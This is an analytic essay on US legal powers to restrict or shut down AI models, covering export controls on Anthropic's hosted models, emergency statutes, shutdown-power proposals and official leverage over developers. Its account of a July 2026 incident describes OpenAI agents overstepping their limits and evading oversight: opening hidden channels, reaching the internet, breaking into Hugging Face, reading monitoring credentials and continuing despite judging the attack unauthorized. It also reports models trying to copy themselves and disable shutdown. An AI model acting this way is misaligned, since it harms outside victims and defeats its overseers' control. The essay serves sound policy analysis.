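A colleague of hers in Toronto would be an easier case for the government in one respect. Any transmission out of the United States can be an export, whether or not it counts as a release, and in his case at least some text has crossed the border. But both cases still raise the question of whether Anthropic handed over the model's weights, the running model or the individual answer.

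### The weights

Rozenshtein considers model weights the best fit for export control, because they are the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review agrees that giving a foreigner access to them is probably a "release" under export rules. Customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would have left ordinary users alone. It would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights directly, and Rozenshtein adds that it might have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

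Even a control on weights would have been new. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put certain model weights on the government's control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown describes the rule as unenforced rather than repealed. Lutnick did not need the list, because a letter under § 744.22 can cover any item subject to the regulations, listed or not.

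Model weights also may not count as "technology", which export law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify the other item. The government could reply that the weights are information needed to use the model. A company could counter that weights are more like object code (the form of a program that a machine executes and a human cannot read), which the deemed-export rule excludes. Neither argument seems obviously right, and the regulations were written long before this question arose.

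### The running model

Lutnick seems to have meant the running model. In the letter, he named the two models as the controlled items, and according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the transactions he listed included "releasing the model" to a foreign person inside the United States. When he lifted the controls on June 30, he again referred to the export and deemed export "of the Mythos or Fable models", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as expanding the law to cover the "mere usage" of a model.

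On this theory, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the engineer by letting her use it. But BIS has usually understood a release as something that reveals the technology. In a 2016 rule, which Harvard Law Review quotes, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one. The engineer sees an explanation of why her program crashes, but not the model's weights, architecture or source code.

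The bureau's record on cloud computing points the same way. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) goes through three advisory opinions:

- In 2009 BIS advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of the data that a customer produces with it and then sends abroad.
- In 2011 it concluded that such a company therefore needs no deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who can reach controlled data on its machines.
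- In 2014 it advised that letting people use a program in the cloud, without downloading it, is not an export of the program.

The 2014 opinion describes the engineer's situation almost exactly. All three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June, according to Mayer Brown, and businesses have relied on them for years. In January, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that BIS does not consider providing cloud services to be an export.

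The opinions do not settle the matter. As Latham & Watkins stress, BIS wrote them about particular facts and never meant them as a complete set of rules. BIS can also change its position. And a frontier model differs from the software BIS had in view in 2014: an online spreadsheet helps a user with work she already knows how to do, whereas Fable 5 may supply expertise that she lacks. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that the regulations cover sending a file but are hard to apply to a model that replies to anyone in real time. These may be good reasons to write a new rule, but they are less convincing as reasons to read one into the existing text.

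The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which makes the government's position even harder to defend. A company can generally give a foreign national in Ohio a working copy of a program in that form without making a deemed export. It would be odd to treat letting her use a program that stays on the company's server as a more serious transfer.

The government's most promising reply is that a customer may obtain some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In a process called distillation, the customer sends the model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic would find this awkward to dispute, because it has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have distilled its models.

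Harvard Law Review answers with the comparison to object code. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing a program a release of its source code, the possibility of distillation should not make using a model a release either. The comparison is useful, but it may understate the government's case, because Anthropic says competitors do distill models. Still, distillation takes many prompts, and the engineer has sent only one. The risk of distillation would more easily justify limits on suspicious bulk use than a rule that treats each foreigner's first question as an export.

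The theory would also apply to many companies besides Anthropic. If the engineer's employer had built an internal tool on Fable 5, the employer might be making a deemed export whenever she used it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* therefore advised businesses to find every program that sends requests to the restricted models and check whether foreign staff or contractors could use it.

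### The individual answer

Rozenshtein has suggested a way around the problem of release. If a model's answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, the answer itself might be "technology". Anthropic plainly releases the answer by sending it to the user.

This would cover very little of what the engineer does. An explanation of a crash in a payroll program is not technology for any controlled item. The government would have a much stronger case if the model gave her working code to break into a power company's network. But the regulations do not cover published information, so they would not apply to an answer that only repeated information from a public report about a software flaw.

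It is also unclear who the exporter would be. In its 2009 opinion, BIS treated the customer as responsible for data produced on rented computers. That reasoning may not apply to a model, which contributes far more to the result than a rented computer does, but the government would have to explain why the two should be treated differently.

The bigger difficulty is that Lutnick restricted two models for all foreigners and all purposes, rather than only restricting dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review notes that he did not specify which controlled items the answers would help anyone to develop. Rozenshtein sees one way to justify the order's breadth, which is that the government might have to block everything as a precaution if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers. The order's legality would then depend on the quality of the safeguards, which the two sides dispute.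 This argument also conflicts with the bureau's position on potential access, because the government would be controlling answers that the model had not yet given.

Of the three theories, this one seems the most likely to support some restriction on a hosted model, though a much narrower one than Lutnick imposed. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have been trying to address the models' offensive output, not claiming jurisdiction over AI models in general. If so, the letter expressed that aim poorly.

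### The exception for published software

Anthropic could plausibly rely on another exception, according to Harvard Law Review. The regulations do not apply to software that a company has published, and Fable 5 was on sale to the general public.

The exception only partly fits Anthropic's case, because the public could buy access but nobody outside the company could obtain the software and pass it on. Anthropic would also be arguing both that its users receive no software and that the public already has it. Lawyers may argue in the alternative, but a judge might notice the inconsistency. The exception would help even less with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. It fits open-weight models much better, because anyone can download them. A developer that publishes its weights may therefore escape export control, and it also loses any practical means of recalling the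 model.

### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

On January 12, 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities export law now regulates, which are exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a location other than the item's, if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The engineer in Ohio, using a server in Virginia, would fall within that definition.

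The House's move to grant BIS power over remote access suggests that BIS did not already have it. In the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, tells the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate's version, said that BIS had no authority to require a licence when foreigners trained AI models remotely on US-controlled chips.

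This is good evidence of how people who follow the subject understood the law before June, but weaker evidence of what the law means. One chamber's vote does not change a statute, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law. Representative Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said only that the laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access. He also said that President Biden had used the Diffusion Rule to take steps against the remote use of American chips, which suggests that at least one administration believed it could take some action without a new law. The members were mainly worried about Chinese firms renting chips, and were not debating whether a chatbot's customers import the chatbot.

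The bill was pending in the Senate Banking Committee in March. If it became law, BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which items and users need a licence, and keep two congressional committees informed of the risk it meant to address. In his June letter, Lutnick claimed much of the same power without writing regulations or informing the committees.

### Emergency economic powers

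The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, he can block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. In some ways the act suits a hosted model better than export law does. The government doesn't have to show that anyone released technology, and Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. The government could plausibly use the act to bar an American company from serving users in named countries, or named foreign organisations wherever they are.

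The act includes an exemption, the Berman Amendment, that bars the president from restricting the import or export of "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A model's written answer looks like information, and Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made this argument when it sued over the June order. The government could reply that a model composes its answers on request, whereas Harvard Law Review describes the Treasury's version of the exemption as covering *preexisting* materials.

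The essay also treats the exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack. That is true of the regulations generally, but not of § 4817, one of Lutnick's two grounds for the order. Section 4817(b)(4) bars the Commerce Department from using that section to control technology that the emergency powers act exempts. Legion's argument is therefore relevant to the order Lutnick issued, as well as to the sanctions the government might have tried. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the complaint invokes both statutes.

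Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued in 2019 under the emergency powers act, declares an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in American information technology. The order targets technology coming into the United States from suppliers that a foreign adversary controls, such as a Chinese maker of network equipment. The emergency it declares superficially resembles the worry about Fable 5, but to use the order against Anthropic, the government would have to apply it to an American supplier selling abroad.

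### The Defense Production Act and wartime communications

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders, if he considers this necessary for national defence. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities for the same purpose. President Biden relied on the act in Executive Order 14110 to make developers report on their largest training runs.

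These are powers to get things made and delivered. A president could conceivably reserve a data centre's chips for defence work, leaving a commercial model too little computing power to run. But he would be claiming that the country needed the chips, when his real reason was that the model was dangerous. The act also allows control of the general civilian market only for materials that are scarce and essential to defence. It does not clearly authorise the government to stop a company from selling a service because the service is unsafe.

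The wartime communications power comes closer to allowing a direct shutdown. Under 47 U.S.C. § 606, part of the Communications Act of 1934, a president who has proclaimed a war or a threat of war can close any facility for wire communication, or have the government take it over, if he considers this necessary for national security. The owner is entitled to compensation. For radio stations, a proclaimed national emergency is enough.

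Congress wrote the act with telephone and telegraph companies in mind. A data centre that runs an AI model is arguably a facility for wire communication, because it receives and sends messages by cable and the act's definition includes equipment and services incidental to transmission. But the data centre mainly computes the reply, and carrying it to the user is a small part of its work. Closing the building's connections would also cut off every other customer in it. A president who proclaimed a threat of war to deal with a jailbreak would be using an extraordinary power for a problem that Congress clearly had not considered.

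### Broad power without a standard

The sanctions and export laws require a foreign connection, so neither directly empowers officials to take an American model away from American users. Lutnick's order had that effect only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its other users. A company that verified its customers' citizenship could obey the same order and keep the model online for Americans.

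Export law is also badly suited to loss of control. If a model escapes from a test environment in California and breaks into an American company's servers, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July, it is hard to see what anyone has exported. A licence requirement would keep foreign staff from working with the model but would not stop the model itself. Although the government claims very wide power over foreign customers' access, it may have no power under export law to act when the danger comes from the model.

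The legal doubts did not delay the June order, and Anthropic complied that evening although it disagreed. A company that ignored such a letter would risk prison for its staff by relying on an unsettled reading of the word "release". In July Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June 2 executive order's process, which is supposed to be voluntary.

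The law lacks a test for when to use the power. Section 744.22 requires an "unacceptable risk" but does not say how likely or serious the harm must be, or what evidence officials need. Hoefer distinguishes two tests officials might apply. Under an incremental-risk test, they would ask whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under a capability test, a dangerous ability would be enough, even if rival models had it too. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 works only under the incremental-risk test. The argument for a capability test is that officials who wait for proof of a new danger may act too late.

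Congress has given some guidance in § 4817, whose process Lutnick appears to have skipped. Departments that identify an emerging technology under that section must consider how far foreign countries have developed it, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. This is close to an incremental-risk test, and it would have required officials to address Anthropic's claim that a Chinese model could reproduce the jailbreak findings.

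BIS could set a standard without a new statute. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish the technical features that concern it in a temporary category of the control list, known as 0Y521, so that every developer would know which features were controlled. This would not resolve the dispute over remote access, but it would replace a private letter to one company with a rule that also applied to its competitors.

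## The case for a shutdown power, and whether an order would work

Export law gives officials no clear way to stop a model that is dangerous at home, and supporters of a dedicated shutdown power want lawmakers to fill that gap. They argue that an AI system can do serious harm faster than ordinary regulation can respond, and that its developer loses money by switching it off and may not notice the danger in time. A company that stops alone also loses ground to rivals that carry on, they say, and only a government can make several companies stop at once. They add that if lawmakers do not write an emergency procedure, officials will improvise one, as the Commerce Department did in June.

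Even if all of this is true, a government order might not stop a dangerous system. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence so far on both points.

### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own) found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had enabled neither messaging nor internet access in many of these experiments.

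A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. The people leading the repair did not know the agents had been communicating. By July 8 the agents were communicating again and had regained access to the internet.

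In the tests, agents had to find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, and Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, according to a chronology by Dubach. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

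Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose system was responsible. OpenAI did not know either, and its agents had meanwhile turned back to the company's internal network. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests. They made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed it on July 21.

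Much of this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people judge the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) independently confirm some of it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes a coordinated hack lasting several days. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

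In the reasoning logs that OpenAI published in August, some agents wrote that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorized and then went ahead. Others refused to take part for that reason. These logs are hard to reconcile with the less alarming account that Fortune (2026) gave a week after the disclosure, which was that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

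Their motive matters little to the case for a shutdown power, since a hospital would suffer as much if the agent attacking it were only trying to pass a test. The test conditions matter more. OpenAI had run the test without many of the protections in its commercial products. When it later ran the same kind of test with the usual ChatGPT set-up, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A rule about how companies conduct dangerous tests might therefore have prevented the intrusion without a shutdown.

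### The argument and its critics

One argument for a shutdown power is speed. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that "every second counts" in an emergency. Representative Lieu has made the related point that companies are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions. The July agents took more than 17,000 recorded actions in a few days, and no agency could have written a rule in that time.

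Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that a government order would be fast enough either. He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, that officials are "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He is probably right about an attack that lasts a weekend. But OpenAI's agents had been getting around their restrictions since May, and they continued for six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. An order that comes too late to stop one attack may still prevent the next. This supports a power that officials can use within days, though a court might also be able to act that quickly.

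**The developer's incentives and blind spots.** If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off their revenue streams. It adds that when companies caught models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each case. Companies do sometimes stop, however. After its agents broke into another company in July, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, paused some training and delayed its largest planned run, at what it called "significant cost". Supporters of a shutdown power can reply that OpenAI acted only after the break-in.

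The incident is better evidence of poor oversight than of greed. The main model was not on sale, so OpenAI would have lost no customers by stopping the test on June 27. Its staff seem to have misjudged the alert, and OpenAI now says it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. Other companies may have similar weaknesses in oversight. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

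But if a developer can overlook a danger in its own logs, an official with less information might also miss it. An outside authority would help mainly when it has information the developer does not, such as from a victim or an intelligence agency, or when the developer has seen the evidence and is explaining it away.

**Competition.** ControlAI says AI companies are in a stand-off, with each justifying going ahead by saying that others would build the same thing more dangerously. Some of the industry's staff seem to agree. In August more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies asked the federal government to help build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an essay on the website of Ted Lieu's office. Thierer answers that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so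 the United States could put its own developers at a disadvantage.

A two-week suspension gives foreign rivals a much smaller opening than a permanent restriction would, so his objection has less force against a rarely used emergency power. Supporters of a shutdown power also say companies are afraid to stop because their rivals would keep selling. An order removes that disadvantage only if it covers every company whose model poses the same danger. In June the Commerce Department instead imposed the disadvantage itself, by stopping one company while its rivals kept selling.

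ControlAI imagines a regulator that learns of an imminent emergency and has to stop several companies' systems quickly. Such an emergency is plausible. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. If researchers found that several models shared a serious flaw, getting their developers to agree on a pause could take too long.

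Reason points to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" to use in severe national-security emergencies. Supporters abandoned it partly because of fears that central control of the internet would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure. An order suspending three named models would be far narrower. ControlAI's proposal, which includes regular drills that shut down *all* advanced AI services, is much closer to the 2010 idea.

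Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down a rogue model. His best evidence that it will otherwise improvise is the June order, which had a disputed legal basis and no published standard. Thierer thinks a statutory power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency.

Thierer may be right about the temptation, but rejecting the bill would not remove it, because officials have already shown that they will act without a statute. If Congress passes a new law but leaves the older powers as they are, officials can still improvise by choosing whichever law requires the least evidence. The proposals also leave basic questions unanswered. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

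### Whether an order would have helped in July

Private companies ended the July incident without a government order. Hugging Face contained the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI began stopping the tests six days later. An order could have improved on this only if officials had known enough to issue it sooner.

An order to OpenAI before July 11 might have prevented the attack. But only OpenAI had the evidence, and nobody there had put it together. A legal duty to report incidents might not have changed this, because employees who saw no need to stop a test were unlikely to have reported it to the government as an emergency.

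During the attack, officials would not have known where to send a shutdown order. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The best opportunity came after Hugging Face's announcement on July 16. Officials could then have ordered every frontier developer to suspend its agents, or to search its records within a day for signs of the attack. A search might have exposed OpenAI's agents up to three days earlier, while they were still gaining control of the company's internal systems. It would have achieved most of what a suspension could have, with far less disruption.

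A general suspension could also have hurt the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the work, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines. A victim without that hardware and expertise would depend on hosted models, which are the easiest for a government to switch off.

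The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the incident. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes events during structured testing and applies to systems a company offers to others. The July case shows that a developer can miss a serious danger for weeks. It is much weaker evidence that a shutdown order is the remedy, and somewhat stronger evidence for compulsory monitoring, faster reporting and a power to demand information.

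### Deciding before the facts are in

METR acknowledges that a full investigation of a misbehaving agent could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Officials who want to act sooner have to compare the cost of a mistaken shutdown with the risk of waiting. A simple rule is to act at once if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the harm happens while a slower process runs its course, *H* is the cost of that harm and *C* is the cost of the shutdown. Note that *p* is not the chance that the model is dangerous in general. A danger that will arise only next year does not justify skipping a hearing this month.

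Here is an illustrative example, in which every figure except Anthropic's total revenue is invented. In May 2026 Anthropic put its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at over $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. Suppose that the government withdraws a model that brings in 30% of this, and that the slower process would take 14 days. Anthropic would lose about $541 million in sales. Suppose also that leaving the model online carries a 5% chance of $10 billion in harm during those 14 days. The expected harm is then $500 million, slightly less than the lost sales, so officials should wait. Small changes in the probability reverse the answer:

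| Chance of $10 billion in harm within 14 days | Expected harm | Decision if the shutdown costs $541 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | Wait |
| 5% | $500 million | Wait, narrowly |
| 6% | $600 million | Act |
| 10% | $1 billion | Act |

The break-even point is about 5.4%, but nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented cyberattack to within a percentage point. In the June dispute, Anthropic and Sacks disagreed by much more than that about how much Fable 5 helped attackers, so both could have applied this rule honestly and reached opposite decisions. The rule is still useful because it identifies the estimates that officials should have to write down and defend.

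The cost estimate is also rough. Lost revenue is a poor measure of the loss to society, because some customers will move to the company's older models or to a competitor, and the company saves the cost of running the model. More seriously, the example leaves out losses to users, including the software firms and security teams that rely on the model. Counting those losses would raise the probability officials need before they act, perhaps by a lot.

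A company pays much of the cost of shutting down its model, while people outside the company may suffer most of the harm from a disaster, so one that considers only its own losses will tend to wait too long. Officials may have the opposite bias, since the public will blame them for a catastrophe but probably not for a company's lost sales.

The rule also assumes that a shutdown would prevent the harm. If an order had only a 50% chance of doing so, the break-even probability in the example would double to about 10.8%.

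### Cutting off the electricity

A shutdown is fairly simple when the developer controls the model and obeys the order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines what happens when the developer cannot or will not act. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control.

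They treat a power cut as the last of six steps, because it is the costliest and least precise:

| Step | Who would act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect the system and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
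| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| Shut down the building | The data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not respond or has lost control of its own systems |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | They overlook one connection, or the legal power proves unsuitable |
| Cut the grid connection | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers abroad |

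Commercial products exist for some of these steps. Axios describes an "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can stop a single agent or a whole company's account and block the credentials the agents need. MuleSoft claims the stop order holds even if an agent tries to evade it. That may be true for credentials the product covers, but OpenAI's agents used login details they had found on the public internet.

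Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized company licenses a frontier model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data centre space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends its owner false records to hide the break-ins. The model's developer cannot stop the agent because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted version. The danger is serious, but not so extreme that officials would ignore the law.

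Officials enforcing a shutdown order would first have to find the building where the model is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a dangerous system could be in many more places than the handful of sites that could have trained it, and those places are smaller and less conspicuous. A company that rents computing power might not know which machines its agent is using.

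Disconnecting the building from the grid might then change nothing, since data centres have their own backup power. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their generators during a heatwave, to leave more electricity for air conditioning, according to Hale (2026), *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*. After a fire at a Virginia substation in 2025, data centres ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb, *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

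Some planned data centers would barely use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that would generate most of their own power on site. Some may never be built. New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for one of the largest sites, which shows that governments have some influence over off-grid power, though they probably couldn't use it to shut down a site within hours.

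The legal delay may matter most. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that power grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people elsewhere. Officials could eventually get a court order, but a rogue agent might copy itself to another site in the meantime.

Governments could shorten this delay in advance. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities approve a data centre's energy supply only if they keep the right to reduce or cut it in an emergency. The recommendation is aimed at heatwaves, but a city could extend the clause to an out-of-control AI system, as long as it also covered the data centre's generators.

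The Brown paper supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Its scenario is hypothetical, and Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might disregard legal obstacles in a true national catastrophe. Their finding also applies only to cutting off electricity. A willing data-centre operator can switch off its own servers, regardless of the laws governing the grid. If an operator refuses, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. They fault current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how the decision would be carried out.

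### Copies, foreign computers and dependent services

Even a fast power cut fails if the system is already running somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves on other machines, and say that some agents seem able to do so. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' bill*, models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a shutdown mechanism. Al Bayan reports that California's advisers want independent experts to test regularly whether models can resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. Such tests would at least show in advance whether a company's off switch works.

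People can also copy a model deliberately. An order cannot recall weights that a developer has published or a thief has taken, and OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities of those involved in July. Shutting down one hosted model therefore only delays the spread of a dangerous ability. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, though the shutdown may take away the tool they would have used. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls faster shutdown mechanisms perhaps "a minor palliative" when AI systems are improving quickly, because people may not recognise how powerful a system has become until too late.

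A US order also has little force over a foreign company's servers. If an AI agent rents or breaks into computers abroad, American officials need the help of another government, which may doubt their evidence or their motives. ControlAI suggests that national leaders share warnings through a hotline like the one Washington and Moscow set up to manage nuclear risks. Leaders would get warnings faster that way, but each government would still have to decide whether to act.

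Even a carefully targeted order would also interrupt services that depend on the model. As hospitals and public agencies rely more on a model, *C* in the decision rule rises, and officials need a higher probability of harm to justify a shutdown. Shutting down the most widely used models will therefore become the hardest to justify, even if they are no safer than the rest.

ControlAI proposes preparing for a shutdown with drills, for example a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months, with penalties for companies that do not comply. A drill would show which essential services have no backup. But a five-minute drill would reveal little about how those services would cope with losing a model for two weeks, and an industry-wide drill would itself cause some harm.

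### The switch as a target

A group of lawyers and technologists argued in the Washington Examiner (*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*) that a mandatory switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. A mechanism that can stop a widely used AI system in an emergency also attracts anyone who wants to stop it for other reasons. A hostile state might attack the mechanism or send the company a forged order.

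The July incident makes this worry more concrete, because Axios reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's internal systems, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool. Colgan and colleagues consider a similar possibility, that an AI system could take over the computers a company would use to carry out a shutdown order. Attackers could misuse a badly protected shutdown switch, and a rogue AI system could disable it.

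But a company needs some way to stop its own models whether or not the law requires one, and removing it would do little to make anyone safer. The risk depends largely on who controls the switch. If each company keeps its own and carries out orders through its staff, an attacker has to break into each company separately, and an employee can check whether an order is genuine. A switch that officials could operate remotely, or chips that stop working without a government licence, would concentrate the risk. The lawyers' objection is therefore much stronger against those designs than against the House bill, which leaves the switch with the company.

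Thierer expects that companies legally required to have a switch would meet only the minimum standard, which would produce "a sort of false baseline of safety". Regular independent tests would reduce this risk, provided the testers try to defeat the switch rather than just confirm that it exists.

### An order works best on a company that obeys

In June, Anthropic thought the order was mistaken, but it could obey and had a strong reason to avoid prosecution, so it took both models offline that evening. In July, officials could not have given OpenAI's agents an order, and for several days nobody knew that OpenAI was the company to call. A shutdown order therefore works best against a law-abiding company and worst against an escaped system, though supporters often cite escaped systems to justify the power.

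The power could still do some good between these extremes. A company that is careless, or has talked itself out of taking a warning seriously, may still obey an order. On June 27 OpenAI could have stopped its test, and an official with the right information could have told it to. The California plan that CalMatters described targets roughly this kind of company.

A shutdown order is useful only if it comes while the company still controls the model. That is also when officials have the least evidence of harm and outsiders find it hardest to tell a reasonable precaution from a pretext. A law that lets officials act early enough to prevent a model's escape also lets them act against a law-abiding company based on a probability that nobody can check.

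## How the power to shut down a model becomes leverage over its maker

A shutdown power can give officials influence over a company even if they never use it. A company that fears losing its main model, and doubts it could get the model back quickly, has a reason to please those officials. It may then give in on matters unrelated to safety. Critics often call this informal pressure jawboning.

### From discretion to concession

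A hypothetical company sells access to a hosted model. Its chatbot gives unflattering answers about the president's trade policy, and a White House official wants the answers changed. She has no legal power to demand this, but she can influence whether the government restricts the model.

1. The official has discretion. The legal test, an "unacceptable risk", is vague, and researchers keep finding new jailbreaks, so she can usually point to one.
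2. The company would lose money from the first day offline. Some of its customers would move to a competitor, and they might stay there.
3. Relief would come late. The company could sue, but it would lose sales while it waited, and even if it won it would probably not recover them from the government.
4. The official calls to ask about a jailbreak, and mentions the chatbot's answers in the same conversation. The company changes the answers, and no order follows.

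An official abuses the power to shut down a model for safety reasons when she uses it to get something else, such as a change to the model's answers. Asking only for a jailbreak to be fixed would be ordinary regulation. In practice, she may make both requests in one call, and the company may not be sure which of them mattered. A nervous company might even change the answers without being asked.

### What a threat is worth

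A company that cares only about money will concede if

*k* < *q* × *d* × *L*

where *k* is the cost of conceding, *q* is the chance of an order if the company refuses, *d* is the number of days the model would be offline and *L* is the loss per day.

Suppose the model brings in about $39 million a day, the invented share of Anthropic's revenue used earlier to estimate the cost of a shutdown. Suppose also that refusing a demand carries a 25% chance of an order, and that the order would take the model offline for 18 days, as happened with Fable 5. The expected cost of refusing is then about $176 million, so the company should accept any demand that costs it less. If somebody independent could lift an unjustified order within three days, the expected cost would fall to about $29 million.

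| Chance of an order after a refusal | 3 days offline | 18 days offline | 90 days offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12 million | $70 million | $351 million |
| 25% | $29 million | $176 million | $878 million |
| 50% | $59 million | $351 million | $1.76 billion |

These inputs are assumptions. Only the 18 days come from a real case, and in that case the controls ended through negotiation.

Fast review of a shutdown order reduces the government's leverage even if the company never sues, because both sides know what would happen if it did. This works only if the reviewer is willing to lift a bad order. A judge who defers to officials on anything they call national security would quickly rule against the company. Officials could also issue a slightly different order the next day and restart the review period.

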